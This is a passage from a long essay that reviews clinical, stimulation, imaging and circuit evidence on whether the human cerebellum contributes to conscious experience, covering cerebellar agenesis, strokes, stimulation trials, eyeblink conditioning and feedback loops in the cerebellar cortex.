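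Costanzo and colleagues think her symptoms may have come from a combination of the missing cerebellum, the malformed cortex and two rare variants of the gene CSMD1. She also had epilepsy. Nobody can separate these causes in one child, and her doctors did not scan her again after the first assessment. The missing cerebellum also doesn't easily explain why she declined in adolescence, because it had been missing all along, unless growing up requires abilities that only a cerebellum can provide.

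### The myth of the case without symptoms

Anatomists used to tell students that a person could be born without a cerebellum and never know it. In 1994 the neuroscientist Mitchell Glickstein called this a myth and traced it partly to a brain that the anatomy department at Cambridge used for teaching. The brain came from a man now known as H.C., who was said to have moved normally. Glickstein found no evidence of how H.C. had moved, and he found serious movement problems in every properly documented case.

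Boyd (2010) replied in *Cerebellar agenesis revisited* with evidence from his father's folder on H.C., which his brother had found in the family garage. His father had described H.C.'s brain in 1940. H.C. died at 76, and his death certificate listed his occupation as manual labourer. His cerebellum consisted only of a small nodule. The anatomists could not identify an inferior olive either, so he seems to have lacked the source of the climbing fibres as well as the tissue they normally reach.

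The folder also describes H.C.'s mind unusually directly. He entered hospital at 67, where a neurologist found him a simple man with slow, slurred speech and a fair memory for events in his own life, and recorded no hallucinations, delusions or emotional defect. H.C. developed delusions the following year, but the hospital had already diagnosed dementia, which is a more likely cause than his lifelong lack of a cerebellum.

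Lemon and Edgley (2010), commenting on Boyd's paper in *Life without a cerebellum*, found support for both sides. H.C. had led a long and useful life, but the neurologist's remark that he could get around unassisted would also fit a man who walked badly. Lemon and Edgley doubted the story that he had been a hod-carrier who climbed roofs. Some of his problems may have come from illness in old age, so the record cannot show how well he moved when he was working.

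They compared him with H.K., a 59-year-old woman whose agenesis doctors discovered when they scanned her brain after she suddenly lost her hearing. H.K. worked in an electronics workshop. She had never learned to read or write, and had mild to moderate impairments in planning, attention, memory and judging spatial relations. Her clumsiness could account for some of her poor test results, since a person who has struggled to move and speak since infancy has fewer chances to learn. She could also have had other brain defects that the scan did not reveal.

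In *Small but Mighty*, Fiez and Stoodley (2024) extend Glickstein's criticism to thinking and language. They find that every well-studied person with agenesis had both motor and cognitive impairments, such as late walking, slurred speech, delayed language or poor results at school. A few published cases fit this pattern less well. Yu and colleagues counted nine living patients, including their own, of whom one had a completely normal neurological examination and three had completely normal mental development. Costanzo and colleagues cite a patient who had learning difficulties but no problems with movement, and a 22-year-old man who had problems with movement but no learning difficulties. Fiez and Stoodley could reply that these people were not studied closely enough. That may be right, but excluding such cases also makes their generalisation harder to refute.

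People with slurred speech and poor planning are no less conscious than anyone else, so these corrections don't affect the main argument. But they undermine the stronger claim that losing the cerebellum leaves a person's inner life almost unchanged. Someone who has trouble following a conversation or keeping a plan in mind probably has a different stream of thoughts from someone who doesn't.

### Surgery, stroke and degeneration

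The cerebellum lies against the brainstem, which keeps people breathing and awake. Their closeness has confused researchers since the seventeenth century, when the anatomist Thomas Willis concluded that the cerebellum was essential for life. *Disorders of the Cerebellum* attributes his mistake to the crude experiments of the day, which injured the animals' brainstems. Willis's younger contemporary Nicolaus Steno challenged the conclusion and did his own experiments.

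In the nineteenth century the French physiologist Pierre Flourens cut away a young dog's cerebellum slice by slice. In a passage reprinted in W. W. Norton's *Pierre Flourens and the Discrediting of Phrenology*, he wrote that the dog staggered, turned left when it wanted to go right and threw itself forward until it fell. Yet he thought it had kept "all his intellectual faculties, all his senses". Flourens could see that the dog still reacted to things and tried to move, but he couldn't know whether those things looked, sounded or felt the same to it as before.

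Surgeons rarely remove a person's whole cerebellum, because they usually aim to take out a tumour and as little healthy tissue as possible. One eighteen-year-old lost the right cerebellar hemisphere in a tumour operation and had temporary trouble with short-term memory, but doctors noticed no other cognitive deficit. Half of a normal cerebellum contains about 35 billion neurons, so this case shows that a person can lose tens of billions of neurons and still do well on ordinary tests of thinking. We can't infer the effects of total removal from it, because the patient still had the other half.

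Children can react much more severely. Up to a third of those who have an operation in this part of the skull develop cerebellar mutism syndrome, according to *Sensory and motor electrophysiological mapping of the cerebellum in humans* (Ashida, Walsh and colleagues, 2022). They stop speaking for a time, lose muscle tone, and become unstable in mood and behaviour. The most likely cause is damage to the pathway from the cerebellar nuclei through the thalamus to the cortex.

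Mutism is poor evidence that a child's experience has stopped, because it keeps her from describing what she feels. Her emotional outbursts suggest that she still has experiences. Most of these children speak again, and doctors could ask the older ones what they remember of the silent period. If they remembered wanting to speak and failing, the surgery would seem to have affected their ability to report more than their experience. If they remembered having nothing to say, it may have changed their thoughts or motivation too. Even such a change would not show that the experience arose in the cerebellum, because the operation can also deprive large parts of the cortex of their usual input.

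A large cerebellar stroke can put someone in a coma, usually because swelling squeezes the brainstem or blocks the flow of fluid around the brain. Surgeons can relieve the pressure by opening the back of the skull, and they sometimes also cut away dead cerebellar tissue. Patients who then wake up do so without regaining any of their cerebellum, so these comas are not good evidence that consciousness needs it.

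Degenerative diseases progress more slowly and usually cause less pressure. In spinocerebellar ataxia type 6, an inherited disease that mainly destroys Purkinje cells, people typically lose their coordination over decades. The death of these cells gradually cuts the cerebellar cortex off from the rest of the brain, even where many granule cells survive. Patients remain awake and able to describe their symptoms as the disease advances, although their experience should fade if it depended heavily on signals from this tissue. Many related diseases also damage the brainstem or the cerebral cortex, so changes in those patients are harder to attribute to the cerebellum.

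### The cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome

In 1998 the neurologist Jeremy Schmahmann and neuropsychologist Janet Sherman made the best-known case that cerebellar damage affects more than movement. They studied 20 patients with disease confined to the cerebellum, most of whom had had a stroke. Each patient had a neurological examination, bedside tests of mental state, formal tests of thinking and memory, and brain scans.

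The patients had trouble planning, switching between tasks, reasoning abstractly and holding information in mind. Many also struggled with spatial tasks such as copying a complicated drawing. Some made grammatical mistakes or spoke in a flat tone, and some became emotionally blunted or behaved inappropriately. Schmahmann and Sherman named this pattern the cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome. The syndrome was most obvious after damage to the back part of the cerebellum or the vermis, while damage to the front part caused only minor changes in thinking.

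Fiez and Stoodley acknowledge that later studies of adults have given mixed results. They say this is partly because researchers put all cerebellar patients into one group, regardless of which part was damaged. Different parts of the cerebellum connect with different areas of the cortex, so an average over the whole group can hide a serious problem in a few patients. Standard tests were also designed mainly to detect damage to the cerebral hemispheres. In 1992 Fiez and others described a man of 49 with damage on the right side of his cerebellum who did very well on standard tests of memory, intelligence and language. But practice did not improve his performance as it should have, and he did not notice his errors.

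Lemon and Edgley are more sceptical. They note that the deficits tend to be mild, and that people with cerebellar damage have to constantly watch and correct their own movements, which takes attention away from other tasks, including psychological tests. This explanation is convincing for timed tasks and drawings, but less so for faulty grammar or for a patient whose thinking changes while her movements are nearly normal.

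Neither side's evidence is mainly about experience. A doctor who calls a patient emotionally blunted may be responding to a still face and a monotonous voice. Both could be movement problems, and the patient may feel as much as ever. Some people with damage to the cerebellum or its connections laugh or cry when they are not amused or sad. Their expressions are unreliable evidence of their feelings, so researchers have to ask patients whether their feelings have changed.

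### Pleasure, pain and movement

Beth Turner and colleagues report one of the few results that bear directly on what cerebellar patients feel in *The cerebellum and emotional experience* (2007). They showed emotional images to six people who had had a cerebellar stroke and nine healthy volunteers, and scanned their brains. The patients felt less pleasure than the volunteers at images meant to make people happy. Both groups found frightening images equally unpleasant, but the patients had less activity in several regions that normally respond to such images, including the amygdala and parts of the prefrontal cortex. The sample was tiny, however, and a stroke can reduce someone's enjoyment of life without specifically affecting the brain systems that produce pleasure.

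Pain seems to increase after cerebellar damage. Ruth Ruscheweyh and colleagues (2014) tested 30 people between one and eleven years after a cerebellar stroke and found that they rated the same heat as more painful than healthy people did. A placebo also relieved their pain less. The result makes more sense if an intact cerebellum helps other parts of the brain reduce pain than if it produces part of the experience of pain. If it did produce part of the experience, one would expect its loss to weaken pain or remove some aspect of it.

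Vivid hallucinations sometimes follow surgery or strokes near the cerebellum, but they are weaker evidence because neurologists usually trace them to the midbrain or thalamus.

The best comparison with the cerebral cortex is in motion perception. In 1983 Josef Zihl and colleagues described a woman, L.M., who could no longer see most movement after damage towards the back of both cerebral hemispheres. When she poured tea it looked frozen, so she could not tell when to stop. People in a room seemed to be suddenly in one place and then in another. She could still see colours and recognise objects, so she had largely lost one specific part of her visual experience.

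Cerebellar damage also affects the perception of motion, but much less. Barbara Händel and colleagues (2009) showed eight cerebellar patients and 13 healthy people dots moving together among others moving at random. The patients needed a larger share of the dots to move together to tell their direction. They could still see the movement, and they kept their eyes as still as the healthy people did, so poor eye control did not explain the difference. Their cerebral cortex also responded less to the motion, and the people with the weakest cortical responses tended to find the task hardest. This fits the idea that cerebellar signals help the cortex process motion and that the experience of motion arises in the cortex. It doesn't prove it, because the study shows only a correlation between weaker cortical responses and poorer motion perception.

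Damage to certain areas on the underside of the cortex can remove colour vision in a similar way. People with this condition see shapes clearly but describe the world as grey. If the damage is on one side, only half of what they see may lose its colour. Oliver Sacks and Robert Wasserman wrote about a painter who lost his colour vision after a car accident and could no longer imagine colours or dream in them. No well-known cerebellar patient has lost a whole kind of experience so completely.

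One patient of the neurologist Gordon Holmes had damage to the right side of his cerebellum, which affected his right arm. The man told Holmes that his left arm moved without his thinking about it, but that he had to think out each movement of the right. The damage seems to have added to his conscious experience the unwelcome effort of controlling movements that had once been automatic. This fits the idea that a healthy cerebellum handles routine work that the systems that produce experience would otherwise have to do.

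### What the losses can prove

Lemon and Edgley point out that people born without a cerebellum have much milder movement problems than adults who suddenly suffer cerebellar damage. The rest of the brain has evidently learned to perform some of the cerebellum's functions. This compensation can be incomplete. *Learning to live without the cerebellum* describes a middle-aged man with no cerebellum whose scans showed a disturbance in the network of cortical areas that controls planning and attention.

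Other tissue may also have taken over a contribution to experience that the cerebellum might normally make, which limits what we can infer about ordinary brains. Even so, consciousness does not require a cerebellum, because Yu's patient was awake and saying what she felt with no visible cerebellum. At most, someone defending the requirement could say that consciousness needs either a cerebellum or a brain that has developed without one. Adults who remain conscious after losing a large part of their cerebellum make even this weaker claim unlikely, but their cases cannot exclude it because some cerebellar tissue nearly always survives.

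People born without a cerebellum can't reliably report what their experience may lack. Someone born colour-blind often learns of it only from a test, because she has never seen the missing colours. A woman born without a cerebellum could likewise lack some quality in her experience of moving or thinking and have no reason to mention it. L.M., by contrast, noticed at once that she could no longer see motion, because she had seen it for decades.

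Fiez and Stoodley give another reason not to dismiss the cerebellum when patients do well. Some children who lose the whole left hemisphere early in life go on to speak well, yet neuroscientists still believe that most people process language in the left hemisphere. Fiez and Stoodley argue that the same standard should apply to the cerebellum. The comparison is fair for the claim that the cerebellum normally helps with language and thinking. It is less useful for claims about experience, because scientists have much more evidence connecting the left hemisphere with language than connecting the cerebellum with any particular kind of experience.

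The contrast with the cortex is still the strongest clinical reason to think that the cerebellum contributes little to consciousness. Small areas of cortical damage can remove colour or motion from what a person sees, while much larger cerebellar injuries leave both intact. But the comparison is not entirely even, because the motion-blind patient L.M. had damage on both sides of her brain, whereas many cerebellar patients have it on only one. If each half of the cerebellum can compensate for the other, damage to one half might remove nothing that the patient would notice.

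Doctors may also have missed smaller losses because they did not look for them. Neurologists have asked cerebellar patients to touch their noses and walk in straight lines for more than a century, and have given them puzzles and lists of words for several decades. They have much less often asked patients whether music still moves them, whether they can imagine dancing, or whether their voice still sounds like their own.

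## What stimulation, brain imaging and unconscious learning show

Researchers can stimulate a person's brain to change its activity briefly, then stop and ask what was different. Surgeons have done this to the cerebral cortex of awake patients for almost a century. If cerebellar activity is part of an experience, changing that activity should sometimes change the experience. But surgeons usually operate on the cerebellum under general anaesthesia, so there are few first-person reports of what stimulating it does.

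### Feelings evoked from the cerebral cortex

In a preprint, *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*, Lyu, Allen and colleagues (2026) collected the kind of evidence that is missing for the cerebellum. Over 18 years they stimulated 660 sites in 63 patients with electrodes implanted in their brains. The sites were in the cingulate cortex and the precuneus, on the inner surfaces of the hemispheres. They passed a small current between neighbouring contacts, usually for a few seconds, and the patient said what had changed. They counted a response only if it recurred when they repeated the stimulation and grew stronger with more current. Patients reported a feeling in only three of 1,837 sham trials.

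Just over a third of the sites produced a response. At about 16 per cent of sites, people felt a simple sensation or movement in one part of the body, and at another 13 per cent they described something more complex. Some felt detached from themselves or felt as if they were floating in space. Others had foreboding, a changed heartbeat and sensations in the chest and neck, but also felt able to face whatever was coming.

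Stimulation produced no response at nearly two thirds of the sites. In the default-mode network, only about one site in ten produced a response. Few neuroscientists would conclude that the silent sites never contribute to experience, because a burst of current only crudely imitates normal activity. For the same reason, silence at a site in the cerebellum would be equally weak evidence that the site never contributes to experience.

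A response doesn't show that the feeling arose at the electrode either. Lyu and colleagues also traced how signals spread from each site, and found that sites that produced bodily feelings were connected to the posterior insula, a region of cortex deep in the side of the brain. Silent sites only millimetres away lacked these connections. The feeling may therefore depend on the insula, or on both regions together. This problem is worse when stimulating the cerebellum, because its output has to pass through other structures before it reaches the cortex.

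### Electrodes in awake patients

In the early 1970s the neurosurgeon Irving Cooper began placing electrodes on the upper and front surfaces of the cerebellum to treat epilepsy and the stiff muscles of cerebral palsy. He knew that Purkinje cells inhibit their targets, and hoped that stimulating them constantly would calm an overactive brain. According to *A Brief History of Cerebellar Neurostimulation* (Ponce, Klaus and Schutter, 2021), his first results were impressive, but several double-blind studies, in which neither patients nor assessors knew when the current was on, failed to reproduce them. After 25 years Cooper called the benefits modest.

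Robert Heath used similar implants to treat psychiatric illness. He had recorded from the brains of animals and some patients, and believed that the cerebellum was connected with the limbic system, a group of structures important in emotion. He reported improvement in people with depression, epilepsy and brain damage. Other researchers never followed up this work, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the current rather than from the patients' hopes and the attention they received.

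These patients were awake and lived with the stimulation for long periods, so they could say how they felt. According to *The cerebellum and anxiety*, Riklan and colleagues found less "tension-anxiety" in 63 per cent of neurological patients who had chronic cerebellar stimulation, and better mood in 38 per cent. Tension-anxiety got worse in 8 per cent. But a person whose muscles relax or whose seizures stop has good reason to be less anxious, even if the cerebellum plays no part in emotion. Some people, particularly those who are ill, also become more anxious over several months without any stimulation.

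The clearest unpleasant effects were physical. Hua, Abram and Ford (2022), in *Cerebellar stimulation in schizophrenia*, describe a device in the patient's chest, wired to electrodes on the cerebellum and powered through an antenna taped to the skin. Many patients refused to wear the stimulator, and long-term use gave some patients frontal headaches and vertigo. Either symptom could have started outside the cerebellar cortex, because the membranes around the brain are sensitive to pain and the cerebellum is close to the brainstem nuclei involved in balance.

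Most of these findings describe how patients felt over weeks or months. To compare them with the cingulate results, we would need to know what happened in the seconds after a doctor switched the current on or off without the patient knowing. If a patient repeatedly felt dread with the current on, and not during sham trials, that would be much better evidence than a questionnaire at the end of treatment.

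More recently, surgeons have put electrodes deeper, in or near the cerebellar nuclei. Sokal and colleagues followed ten people with cerebral palsy who had stimulation deep in the front of the cerebellum for 2 to 11 years and found that their abnormal muscle contractions decreased. In 2023 Kenneth Baker and colleagues reported a trial in which twelve people with weak arms after a stroke had an electrode implanted in the dentate nucleus, the largest of the cerebellar nuclei. Most regained some movement during rehabilitation.

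The nuclei are in one respect a better target than the cerebellar cortex for studying experience, because an electrode there acts directly on the cells that send signals to the thalamus. But these trials were designed to measure movement. Doctors already ask about side effects when they adjust such a device, so it would take little more effort to vary the current without telling the patient and record everything she notices.

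### Stimulation under anaesthesia

Surgeons have mapped the cerebellum more directly while removing tumours. In *Mapping motor representations in the human cerebellum*, Mottolese and colleagues stimulated the back of the cerebellum in 20 patients whose tumours lay outside it. Two seconds of current could move a single joint on the same side of the body. Stimulating different regions moved the head, face or legs, while arm movements came from a wider area that overlapped with the face and leg regions. *Sensorimotor mapping of the human cerebellum during pineal region surgery* (2015) also reports same-side contractions, and maps the neck muscles to a part of the vermis associated with eye movements.

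Stimulating a region between these areas mostly produced no response. Mottolese and colleagues inferred from the speed of the responses that the signals had reached the muscles through the brainstem, not the cerebral cortex. We can learn little about experience from these movements, because surgeons normally do such operations under general anaesthesia, so nobody could ask what a movement felt like. A current that makes a hand twitch through the brainstem might also cause no feeling except that of the hand moving.

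Ashida and colleagues tried the same approach in five patients under the anaesthetic propofol, but stimulating the cerebellar surface produced no detectable muscle activity. They note that only 8 per cent of sites had produced a response in the earlier study. In eight other patients, they stimulated a limb and found electrical responses on the cerebellum in only two. Five of the other six had a normal response over the cerebral cortex, so the signal had reached the brain in those patients.

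Anaesthetics strongly suppress the pathways from the spinal cord to the cerebellum, which may explain some of these failures. The tumours may also have damaged tissue, and some of the responsive tissue may lie in folds too deep for a surface electrode. In one patient, a scan before surgery had shown activity related to toe movements 8 millimetres below the surface that the surgeons later stimulated. These failures are no evidence that the cerebellum lacks experience, because the method also failed to detect functions that the cerebellum is known to have.

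### Timing, mood and magnetic pulses

Transcranial magnetic stimulation can be used on awake people without surgery. A coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse that induces a current in the tissue beneath. Repeated pulses can change how responsive that tissue is for some time afterwards.

The results fit best with what neuroscientists already think the cerebellum does. In 2007 Giacomo Koch and colleagues found that repeated pulses over the side of the cerebellum made people worse at reproducing intervals of about half a second, but not about two seconds. *Cerebellar Contributions to Action and Cognition* (2025), a review, concludes that people need the cerebellum to judge the length of a short, isolated interval, rather than to pick up a rhythm.

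This may reflect a change in experience, because half a second might seem longer or shorter after the pulses. But people may instead have perceived the interval as before and reproduced it less accurately. The experimenters could help separate these explanations by asking people to compare two intervals without timing any movement of their own.

Effects on emotion are less consistent. Dennis Schutter and colleagues found that fast pulses over the middle of the cerebellum improved the mood of healthy volunteers, and that slow pulses there strengthened negative mood in a later experiment. The first experiment was a pilot study, and *The cerebellum and anxiety* notes that Schutter's group admitted its mood measurements lacked objectivity. In other experiments that Ponce and colleagues review, magnetic pulses made people worse at regulating their emotions or at telling emotional faces apart.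 The effect on telling faces apart may concern recognising other people's emotions more than feeling one's own.

Experiments with weak electric currents through the scalp are a further reason for caution. Newstead and colleagues placed one electrode over the left frontal lobe and another over the right cerebellum of healthy people, whose mood improved about as much whichever way the current ran. In theory, the two directions should have opposite effects on the tissue. Either the theory is too simple or the improvement had another cause, such as taking part in an experiment that was supposed to make people feel better.

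Trials in schizophrenia show how much the comparison group matters. *Advances in Cerebellar TMS Therapy* describes studies in which repeated stimulation of the vermis reduced negative symptoms, which include loss of motivation and pleasure, sometimes for months. But Hua and colleagues summarise one of the more rigorous trials, in which Basavaraju and colleagues gave 30 patients real stimulation and 30 a sham that made the same sound. Negative symptoms and depression improved over time in both groups, with no detectable extra benefit from real stimulation, even though only real stimulation strengthened the connection between cerebellar activity and activity in parts of the frontal lobe. Two people in the real group reported symptoms of mania or a milder form of it, which may be a real effect on mood but could also be chance.

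### Why weak effects are hard to interpret

The cells most likely to respond to a cerebellar pulse are inhibitory. In the best-studied case, as Ponce and colleagues explain, a magnetic pulse over the cerebellum excites Purkinje cells, which inhibit the cerebellar nuclei. The nuclei then send less excitation through the thalamus to the motor cortex. If a second pulse reaches the motor cortex 5 to 7 milliseconds after the first, it produces a smaller muscle twitch than usual. So exciting the cerebellar cortex can reduce the cerebellum's output to the rest of the brain.

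If a volunteer feels slightly sad after such a pulse, it may therefore be because her frontal cortex has lost some of its usual input. This explanation relies only on connections that anatomists have already found, so it is simpler than supposing that her sadness consists partly of the new activity in her Purkinje cells.

It can even be uncertain whether stimulation raises or lowers activity in the cerebellum. Moruzzi found in animals that stimulating the same region of the cerebellum could reduce or increase muscle stiffness, depending on the frequency. Critics of Cooper cited earlier evidence that his electrodes might inhibit nearby Purkinje cells, although the treatment was supposed to make them more active. Researchers can't conclude that a feeling survives a loss of cerebellar activity if they don't know whether activity went down.

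The current may also act outside the cerebellum. Nineteenth-century physiologists suspected that some of the movements they evoked came from current spreading to the brainstem. Such spread would be a serious problem for any report of fear, because stimulating the grey matter in the centre of the midbrain, just in front of the cerebellum, can terrify an awake patient. Even when the current stays within the cerebellum, its effects spread to other regions. Miterko, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Consensus Paper*, list connections from the cerebellar nuclei to the thalamus, the balance nuclei and the locus coeruleus (a small brainstem group that helps to regulate alertness), and less direct ones to the basal ganglia, hypothalamus and hippocampus.

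Stimulation can also cause neck pain, because neck muscles cover the back of the skull, where researchers hold the coil. An early electrical method caused painful contractions. Magnetic pulses are gentler, but one patient in Basavaraju's trial still had neck pain. A sham that only clicks does not imitate this, so people may guess which treatment they are getting. Pain can also worsen people's mood and distract them from tasks such as judging a half-second interval.

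Researchers could address these problems by stimulating the neck muscles on their own, testing several cerebellar sites at the same level of discomfort, and recording from the cortex throughout. Current evidence supports the claim that cerebellar stimulation sometimes modulates experience, but it gives no particular reason to think that the cerebellum contributes to experience.

### Cerebellar activity at different levels of consciousness

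Coppola bases his case for taking the cerebellum more seriously largely on brain imaging. His study with colleagues, *The complexity of the stream of consciousness*, used magnetic resonance imaging to track changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. It compared 18 healthy volunteers, awake and under moderate sedation, with 23 patients who had severe brain injuries. Eleven patients were minimally conscious, meaning they showed limited signs of awareness. The other twelve had unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, in which patients open their eyes but doctors find no signs of awareness.

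Coppola and colleagues divided each scan into overlapping 48-second windows. For each window they calculated how closely activity in each brain region rose and fell with activity in the others, then compared the windows to see how this pattern of connections changed. In more conscious people the pattern changed faster and less predictably, but at a steadier rate. The pattern at one time was also related in a more complex way to the patterns at more distant times.

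They repeated the analysis for the cortex, the cerebellum and the remaining structures beneath the cortex. In the table, an odds ratio of 1 means a measure had no relation to the level of consciousness, and a small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce such a strong relation. The last row comes from a further analysis of how freely activity varied around the brain's fixed wiring, which excluded the sedated volunteers.

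| Measure | Cortex | Structures beneath it | Cerebellum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | 3.67 (p = 0.001) | 3.53 (p < 0.001) | 2.76 (p = 0.07) |
| Steadiness of that speed | 3.42 (p < 0.001) | 2.73 (p < 0.001) | 3.58 (p = 0.05) |
| Unpredictability | 3.24 (p < 0.001) | 2.55 (p < 0.001) | 2.58 (p = 0.09) |
| Complexity over longer times | 6.60 (p < 0.001) | 3.98 (p < 0.001) | 2.14 (p = 0.09) |
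| Freedom from fixed wiring | 5.42 (p = 0.003) | 3.84 (p < 0.001) | 3.36 (p = 0.001) |

The first four cerebellar results are borderline, and the fifth is stronger. The first four point in the expected direction, and one odds ratio is slightly higher than the cortex's, but the estimates are much less certain. When Coppola and colleagues put all three parts of the brain into one calculation, however, the cortex (p = 0.01) and the structures beneath it (p < 0.001) still helped predict a person's level of consciousness, while the cerebellum no longer clearly did (p = 0.07).

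We would expect this if cerebellar activity mostly follows activity in the cerebral cortex, where much of the cerebellum's input begins. Blood flow in the cerebellar cortex also seems to reflect incoming signals more than the firing of Purkinje cells, so a scanner could detect the change in input even if the cerebellum's output had stayed the same.

The combined calculation doesn't prove this explanation. With about 40 people, a small independent effect could easily miss the usual threshold of 0.05, and the p-value of 0.07 is close to it. Statistics also can't show which of two regions matters more for experience if they constantly influence each other. Coppola and colleagues conclude fairly modestly that a normally developed cerebellum probably helps to shape the stream of consciousness. It could do this by modulating an experience that arises elsewhere.

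The two groups also differed in how they were injured. Nine of the eleven minimally conscious patients had suffered head trauma, but most of the unresponsive ones had been deprived of oxygen. Purkinje cells are among the first neurons to die without oxygen, so the groups' cerebella may have differed because of the type of injury and not because of consciousness. Choosing patients whose brains looked relatively intact would have reduced this problem, but a scan can't show the loss of scattered cells.

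Sedation studies avoid this problem because they compare each healthy person with herself. But propofol acts on inhibitory connections throughout the brain, including those in the cerebellum. It would be more informative to compare people woken from the same stage of sleep, some of whom had been dreaming and some not. A difference in cerebellar activity between these groups, after allowing for differences in the cortex, would be harder to explain as an effect of drugs, injury or incoming signals.

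### Learning to blink without knowing why

Researchers use imaging to test whether cerebellar activity changes when consciousness fades. They can also test whether the cerebellum can do its own work while the person remains unaware of it. The best-studied case is eyeblink conditioning, in which an experimenter plays a tone and then blows a puff of air at the eye. People blink at the puff from the start, and after many repetitions they also begin to blink at the tone, just in time to protect the eye.

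In the cerebellum, mossy fibres carry signals about the tone, and climbing fibres signal the puff. Over many trials, certain Purkinje cells learn to pause shortly before the puff is due, which lets the nuclei trigger the blink. According to *Cerebellar Contributions to Action and Cognition*, the cerebellum is essential for the learned blink but not for the reflex. *Memory systems of the brain* (2020) reports that rabbits can learn and remember the response even without their forebrain, which includes the cerebral cortex.

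That is true of the simpler form, delay conditioning, in which the tone is still sounding when the puff arrives. In trace conditioning, a silent gap of about half a second separates the tone from the puff. Trace conditioning needs the hippocampus as well as the cerebellum, presumably because something has to bridge the gap.

In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire tested whether people had to know that a sound predicted a puff of air to the eye in order to learn to blink at it. Participants watched a silent film while hearing two sounds, only one of which predicted the puff. Afterwards they answered true-or-false questions about how the sounds and the puff were related. In delay conditioning, people who had not noticed the relation learned to blink at the right sound about as well as those who had. In trace conditioning, only those who had noticed it learned. Patients with amnesia from hippocampal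 damage learned the delay form but not the trace form.

Clark and Squire then manipulated what people knew. Explaining the relation between the stimuli in advance helped with trace conditioning, while a demanding second task prevented it. The results suggested that the cerebellum can learn a simple relation by itself, but that learning across a gap in time needs the systems that also give a person conscious knowledge.

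Other researchers have not been able to confirm that people can learn the delay form without awareness. In 2011 Peter Lovibond and colleagues ran both forms of conditioning and found that, even in the delay form, people learned to distinguish the two signals only if they were aware of how the signals related to the air puff. In 2016 Gabrielle Weidemann, Michelle Satkunarajah and Lovibond hid the relation between a visual signal and the puff by mixing two separate reaction-time tasks. Many participants paid attention to the signal over many trials without realising that it predicted the puff, and they did not learn to blink selectively. When the experimenters told people about the relation, learning increased greatly.

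These failures are a serious problem for the claim that awareness makes no difference to delay conditioning, but they don't show that the cerebellum can never learn without awareness. Both experiments required people to respond differently to two signals, which is harder than learning about one. People who know the relation may also blink partly on purpose, which would make awareness look more important than it is.

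An older experiment by Pierre Perruchet used a single tone, followed by a puff of air half the time. After several puffs in a row, people expected the next tone to bring no puff, yet they became more likely to blink at it. This is hard to explain if their conscious expectations caused the blinks, though part of the reason may be that recent puffs make the eye more reactive. The rabbits are perhaps the best evidence, since a circuit that can learn without a forebrain surely doesn't need human verbal knowledge, but rabbits can't report what they are aware of.

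Even Clark and Squire's original result would prove less about experience than it first seems to. Their participants heard the sounds and felt the puffs, but some didn't know that one predicted the other. Someone can experience every part of a pattern without noticing the pattern, as when a listener hears a musical theme return and doesn't recognise it. A questionnaire at the end also tests memory. A patient with amnesia could realise during a trial that a puff was coming and have forgotten this ten minutes later.

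Successful cases of unaware learning show at most that the cerebellum can use information that the person being questioned is unaware of. Like the evidence from surgery, they can't rule out a separate experience in the cerebellum, because the person couldn't report it.

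## Whether the cerebellum is as one-way and modular as claimed

Explanations of why the cerebellum might lack experience depend heavily on the claims that signals pass through it in a single direction and that its modules barely interact. Researchers have tested both claims mainly in mice, and have found feedback at nearly every stage of the circuit. But the kind of feedback matters, because a loop that inhibits a few neighbouring cells is very different from one that lets distant regions excite each other.

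### Loops inside the cerebellar cortex

The best-known loop joins granule cells to Golgi cells, inhibitory cells in the same layer. Granule cells excite Golgi cells through parallel fibres, and Golgi cells inhibit granule cells in return. Mossy fibres also excite Golgi cells. According to *Integration and regulation of glomerular inhibition in the cerebellar granular layer circuit*, Eccles, Llinás and Sasaki discovered that Golgi cells inhibit granule cells in 1964, 40 years before Tononi used the cerebellum as evidence for his theory. The description "purely feedforward" was therefore never strictly accurate.

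*Increased understanding of complex neuronal circuits in the cerebellar cortex* (Jun, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives a ratio of one Golgi cell to several hundred or thousand granule cells. Each Golgi cell's axon branches widely, so one cell can inhibit many granule cells at once. This suits it to adjusting their overall activity, but not to sending a separate signal back to each one.

Purkinje cells also feed back into the cerebellar cortex. Before a Purkinje cell's axon leaves for the nuclei, it gives off side branches called collaterals. One theory was that these connected Purkinje cells to one another only in young animals. Witter, Rudolph and colleagues (2016), in *Purkinje cell collaterals enable output signals from the cerebellar cortex*, found collaterals on all the Purkinje cells they examined in mice aged 12 to 90 days. They also bred mice whose Purkinje cells fire in response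 to light, and recorded which other cells this firing inhibited. In month-old mice, it inhibited 28 of 29 Purkinje cells, 11 of 12 Lugaro cells (another inhibitory type) and 9 of 29 interneurons in the outer layer, but none of the 19 Golgi cells. In 90-day-old mice, it inhibited all 12 Purkinje cells tested.

These collaterals make contacts over only about 0.2 millimetres, in a narrow plane that runs along the microzone. Witter and colleagues estimate that each Purkinje cell receives signals from only five to ten others. The collaterals therefore provide plenty of feedback inside a microzone but hardly any between microzones.

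Inhibitory feedback can still make activity last. When two groups of Purkinje cells inhibit each other, extra firing in the first suppresses the second, which then inhibits the first less. Purkinje cells fire spontaneously, so neither group needs the other to excite it. Witter and colleagues cite a computer model in which this arrangement changed firing rates for tens of seconds. This effect has been seen only in a model, but it shows that a circuit can hold a state that long without cells that excite one another.

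Purkinje cells can also influence the granule cells from which they receive most of their input. *Purkinje Cells Directly Inhibit Granule Cells in Specialized Regions* (Guo, Witter and colleagues, 2016) reports direct inhibition, mostly in lobules that control eye movements or process signals about balance. Elsewhere, Purkinje cells may affect granule cells less directly. Purkinje cells inhibit Lugaro cells, which probably inhibit Golgi cells, which inhibit granule cells. If a Purkinje cell fired more, the Lugaro cells would fire less, the Golgi cells more and the granule cells less, which would reduce the excitation reaching the Purkinje cell.

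Unipolar brush cells are the main exception to the rule that interneurons in the cerebellar cortex are inhibitory. Each takes input from a single mossy fibre and excites granule cells or other unipolar brush cells. This excitation can prolong a brief signal. Jun and colleagues report that unipolar brush cells are common in regions concerned with balance and relatively rare elsewhere, although they are more widespread in larger mammals, including humans. A ring of these cells would form an excitatory loop, but anatomists usually describe chains leading towards granule cells. Guo, Rudolph and colleagues (2021), in *Purkinje cell outputs selectively inhibit a subset of unipolar brush cells*, found that Purkinje cells in mice slowly inhibit almost all unipolar brush cells of one chemical type.

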